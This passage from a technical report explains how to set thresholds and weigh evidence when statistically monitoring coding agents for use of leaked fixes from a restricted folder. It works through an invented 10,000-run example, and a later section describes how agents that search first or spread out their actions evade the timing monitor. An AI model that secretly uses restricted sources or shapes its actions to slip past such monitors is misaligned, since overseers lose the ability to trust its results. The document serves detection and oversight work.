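For α = 2% and δ = 5%, this gives 149 runs, and the threshold is the highest score in any of those runs. With 500 clean runs, the threshold can be the fifth-highest of the runs' maximum scores, which lets the test catch more leaks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker guarantee, that the rate is acceptable on average over possible sets of calibration runs. For a 2% rate, this takes at least 49 runs. On mathematics problems and harmful conversations, the paper's single threshold performed about as well as more complex monitors and raised alarms earlier.

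Limiting false alarms can make a monitor miss many bad runs. On one question-answering dataset, Sadhuka and colleagues aimed to flag no more than 40% of good runs. When they treated the monitor's raw scores as probabilities, it flagged 60%. Setting the threshold from the maxima reduced this to 12%, but the monitor then caught only 36% of the bad runs. A version that also learned how scores differ between good and bad runs caught 78% of the bad runs and flagged 31% of the good ones. Learning that difference for leaks would require runs with planted leaks.

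No threshold works if an honest agent finds the exact line early in more than 2% of clean runs. Those runs all get the top score of 8.6, so flagging only runs with that score would still flag too many honest ones. The monitor then needs either harder tasks or a more distinctive detail, such as the exact wording of the change.

Using several scores in the monitor is also repeated testing. Ye had four measures of how an agent divided its search, and corrected for this by recalculating all four in every reshuffling and comparing each real result with the largest of the four reshuffled values. This correction raised one p-value from 0.016 to 0.034.

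### A worked example with 10,000 runs

In this invented example, a company gives a coding agent 10,000 bugs whose fixes are not yet public. Some of the fixes are in a restricted folder, and nobody kept a record of who opened it. In 1% of runs, the agent finds a fix there and uses it. The timing test flags 80% of these runs and 2% of the others.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Used a leaked fix | 100 | 80 |
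| Did not | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 278 |

Of the 278 alerts, 80 are real cases, so the precision is about 29%. If reviewing an alert cost $300, roughly what METR spent per transcript in its investigation, the company would pay about $83,000 to review them all, or just over $1,000 per real case.

Now the company adds a second check. It searches each flagged patch for unusual wording from the official fix, such as an odd variable name, and finds some in 80% of the runs that used a leak and 4% of those that did not. The likelihood ratio is 20, so

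odds of a leak = 80/198 × 20 ≈ 8.1, a probability of about 89%.

About 8 of the 198 false alerts pass the second check, along with 64 of the 80 real cases. The check therefore removes nearly all the false alerts but also discards 16 real cases.

A likelihood ratio of 20 would be hard to reach. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) measured how well people could spot deliberate sabotage in records of research done with AI. At a threshold of 50% confidence, the auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. A check with that ratio would raise the 29% only to 39%.

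### How memorisation breaks the calculation

Multiplying the odds by 20 assumes that a false alarm from the timing test doesn't make a false alarm from the second check more likely. But memorisation can cause both. The fixes in the example are new, but some may copy older patches that the model saw in training. A model that remembers such a patch may go straight to the right line and reproduce the patch's odd variable name.

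Suppose this explains 90 of the 198 false alerts, and the unusual wording appears in 80% of those 90 and in 4% of the other 108. The second check then passes about 72 + 4 = 76 false alerts along with the 64 real ones. The probability of a leak, given an alert that passes, is 64/140, or about 46%, and the second check's likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 2.

The company should measure the 4% on clean runs that the timing test has flagged. Remembered patches may be common among those runs but rare among clean runs overall, so measuring it on all clean runs would not reveal the problem. The company should also group the alerts by task, since every copy of the model has the same memory. If 30 alerts come from ten bugs and the agent makes the same early edits on those bugs in clean reruns, all 30 probably have the same innocent explanation.

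Disguising the project can also help. If the early edit disappears in a disguised project without the restricted folder, memory becomes a more likely explanation. When Chen and colleagues removed the familiar features of code repositories, performance fell by 6.0% to 14.4%, and the models used most of their additional actions to explore the code. But a disguise may not hide enough. In Ye's study, the models could still identify 66% and 79% of the masked companies from the text of their filings.

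### Other base rates and error rates

The company would not know that its base rate was 1%. The table gives the precision of the timing test alone for other values, assuming that it still catches 80% of leaks:

| Base rate | 0.1% of innocent runs flagged | 2% flagged | 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 44% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 89% | 29% | 7% |
| 5% | 98% | 68% | 30% |

At a 1% base rate, reducing the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% improves precision as much as the second check does, because each multiplies the odds that a flagged case is a leak by 20. The lower rate would also keep all 80 real cases if the test still caught as many leaks, but making a timing test that much stricter would probably cause it to miss more.

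*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold based on how many alerts a team can handle. A team that could review only 100 runs would need a stricter threshold than the one that produced 278 alerts.

Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies this idea to audits that test a model for many kinds of behaviour. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of all m runs from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

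k-th lowest p-value ≤ q × k/m,

where q is the acceptable share of false alerts. It then flags the first k runs. To flag 89 of 10,000 runs with q = 10%, the 89th p-value can be at most 0.00089. A p-value from n comparisons can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so the monitor would need more than 1,100 comparisons per run. The guarantee also holds only if the comparisons cover every innocent explanation. If they use borrowed facts alone, they leave out memory and good inference, and far more than 10% of the alerts could be false.

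### Agents that wait or spread out their actions

The test can miss an agent that has read the official fix if the agent runs an ordinary search before making the edit. In the calendar run, the same change at step 12 would score zero, because a search had identified the line at step 11. The delay need not be deliberate, since some agents always look around before they edit. If the agent searched first in 30% of the leaking runs that the test would otherwise catch, the test would catch 56 leaks instead of 80, and its precision would fall from 29% to 22%. A permitted source that appears early in the run also makes leaks harder to catch, because it leaves little time in which an action can be suspicious.

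Leaked information is also harder to detect if it affects only a few actions or a few runs. Ye simulated this by taking logged searches from 28 tasks and redirecting a random 10% of the steps that concerned a company towards the one the model remembered better:

| Measure | Detected when all 28 tasks were affected | Detected when 8 were affected |
|---|---|---|
| First five steps | 99.7% | 33.5% |
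| Whole run | 100% | 85.0% |

The whole-run measure lost less because it averaged over more steps. For the same reason, a test that uses only the highest-scoring action will miss an agent that makes many slightly suspicious moves. A monitor could add a second score that sums over the run, and correct for using two scores. Comparing several runs of the same agent can also reveal a weak pattern, but makes it harder to tell which run used the leak.

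### What each level of evidence justifies

In the 10,000-run example, the evidence could support these responses:

| Evidence | Probability of a leak | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 0.2% | Keep the log for the usual period |
| Timing alert | 29% | Preserve all the records and review the run |
| Alert and an independent second check | 89% | Withhold the result, rerun the task and restrict the suspected source |
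| Access record, or a planted detail in the agent's work | Close to 100% | Report that the agent had the information and, if its work contains the detail, used it |

If the company withholds the results of the 72 runs that pass both checks, it will be wrong about eight of them, but a rerun can correct that. Publicly accusing someone of cheating is harder to undo, and an error rate of one in nine would be too high. An accusation against a developer or an employee also requires evidence about what that person knew or did, because the agent may have found the folder without anyone's help.

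The kind of evidence matters as well as the probability. Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents roughly as an auditor would, with records from an exchange or another outside party first, internal logs, repeated runs and inspection of the model next, and the agent's own explanation last. They would not approve any stage of an agent's work based only on the agent's own explanation. For teams of agents, they cite a benchmark on which the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. An investigator may therefore be fairly sure that a team used leaked information without being able to say which agent obtained it or when.

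The total number of alerts can also be evidence that information leaked. With no leak and a false-positive rate of 2%, the test should have flagged about 200 of the 10,000 runs, but it flagged 278. If the 2% rate is correct, the excess of 78 is too large to be chance, and the company could reasonably lock the folder for every agent without deciding which runs had used it. But if the true rate were 2.8%, false positives alone could account for all 278 alerts. An estimate of 2% from 500 clean runs has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so it can't rule out a rate of 2.8%. The company would need about 1,300 clean runs to rule that out.
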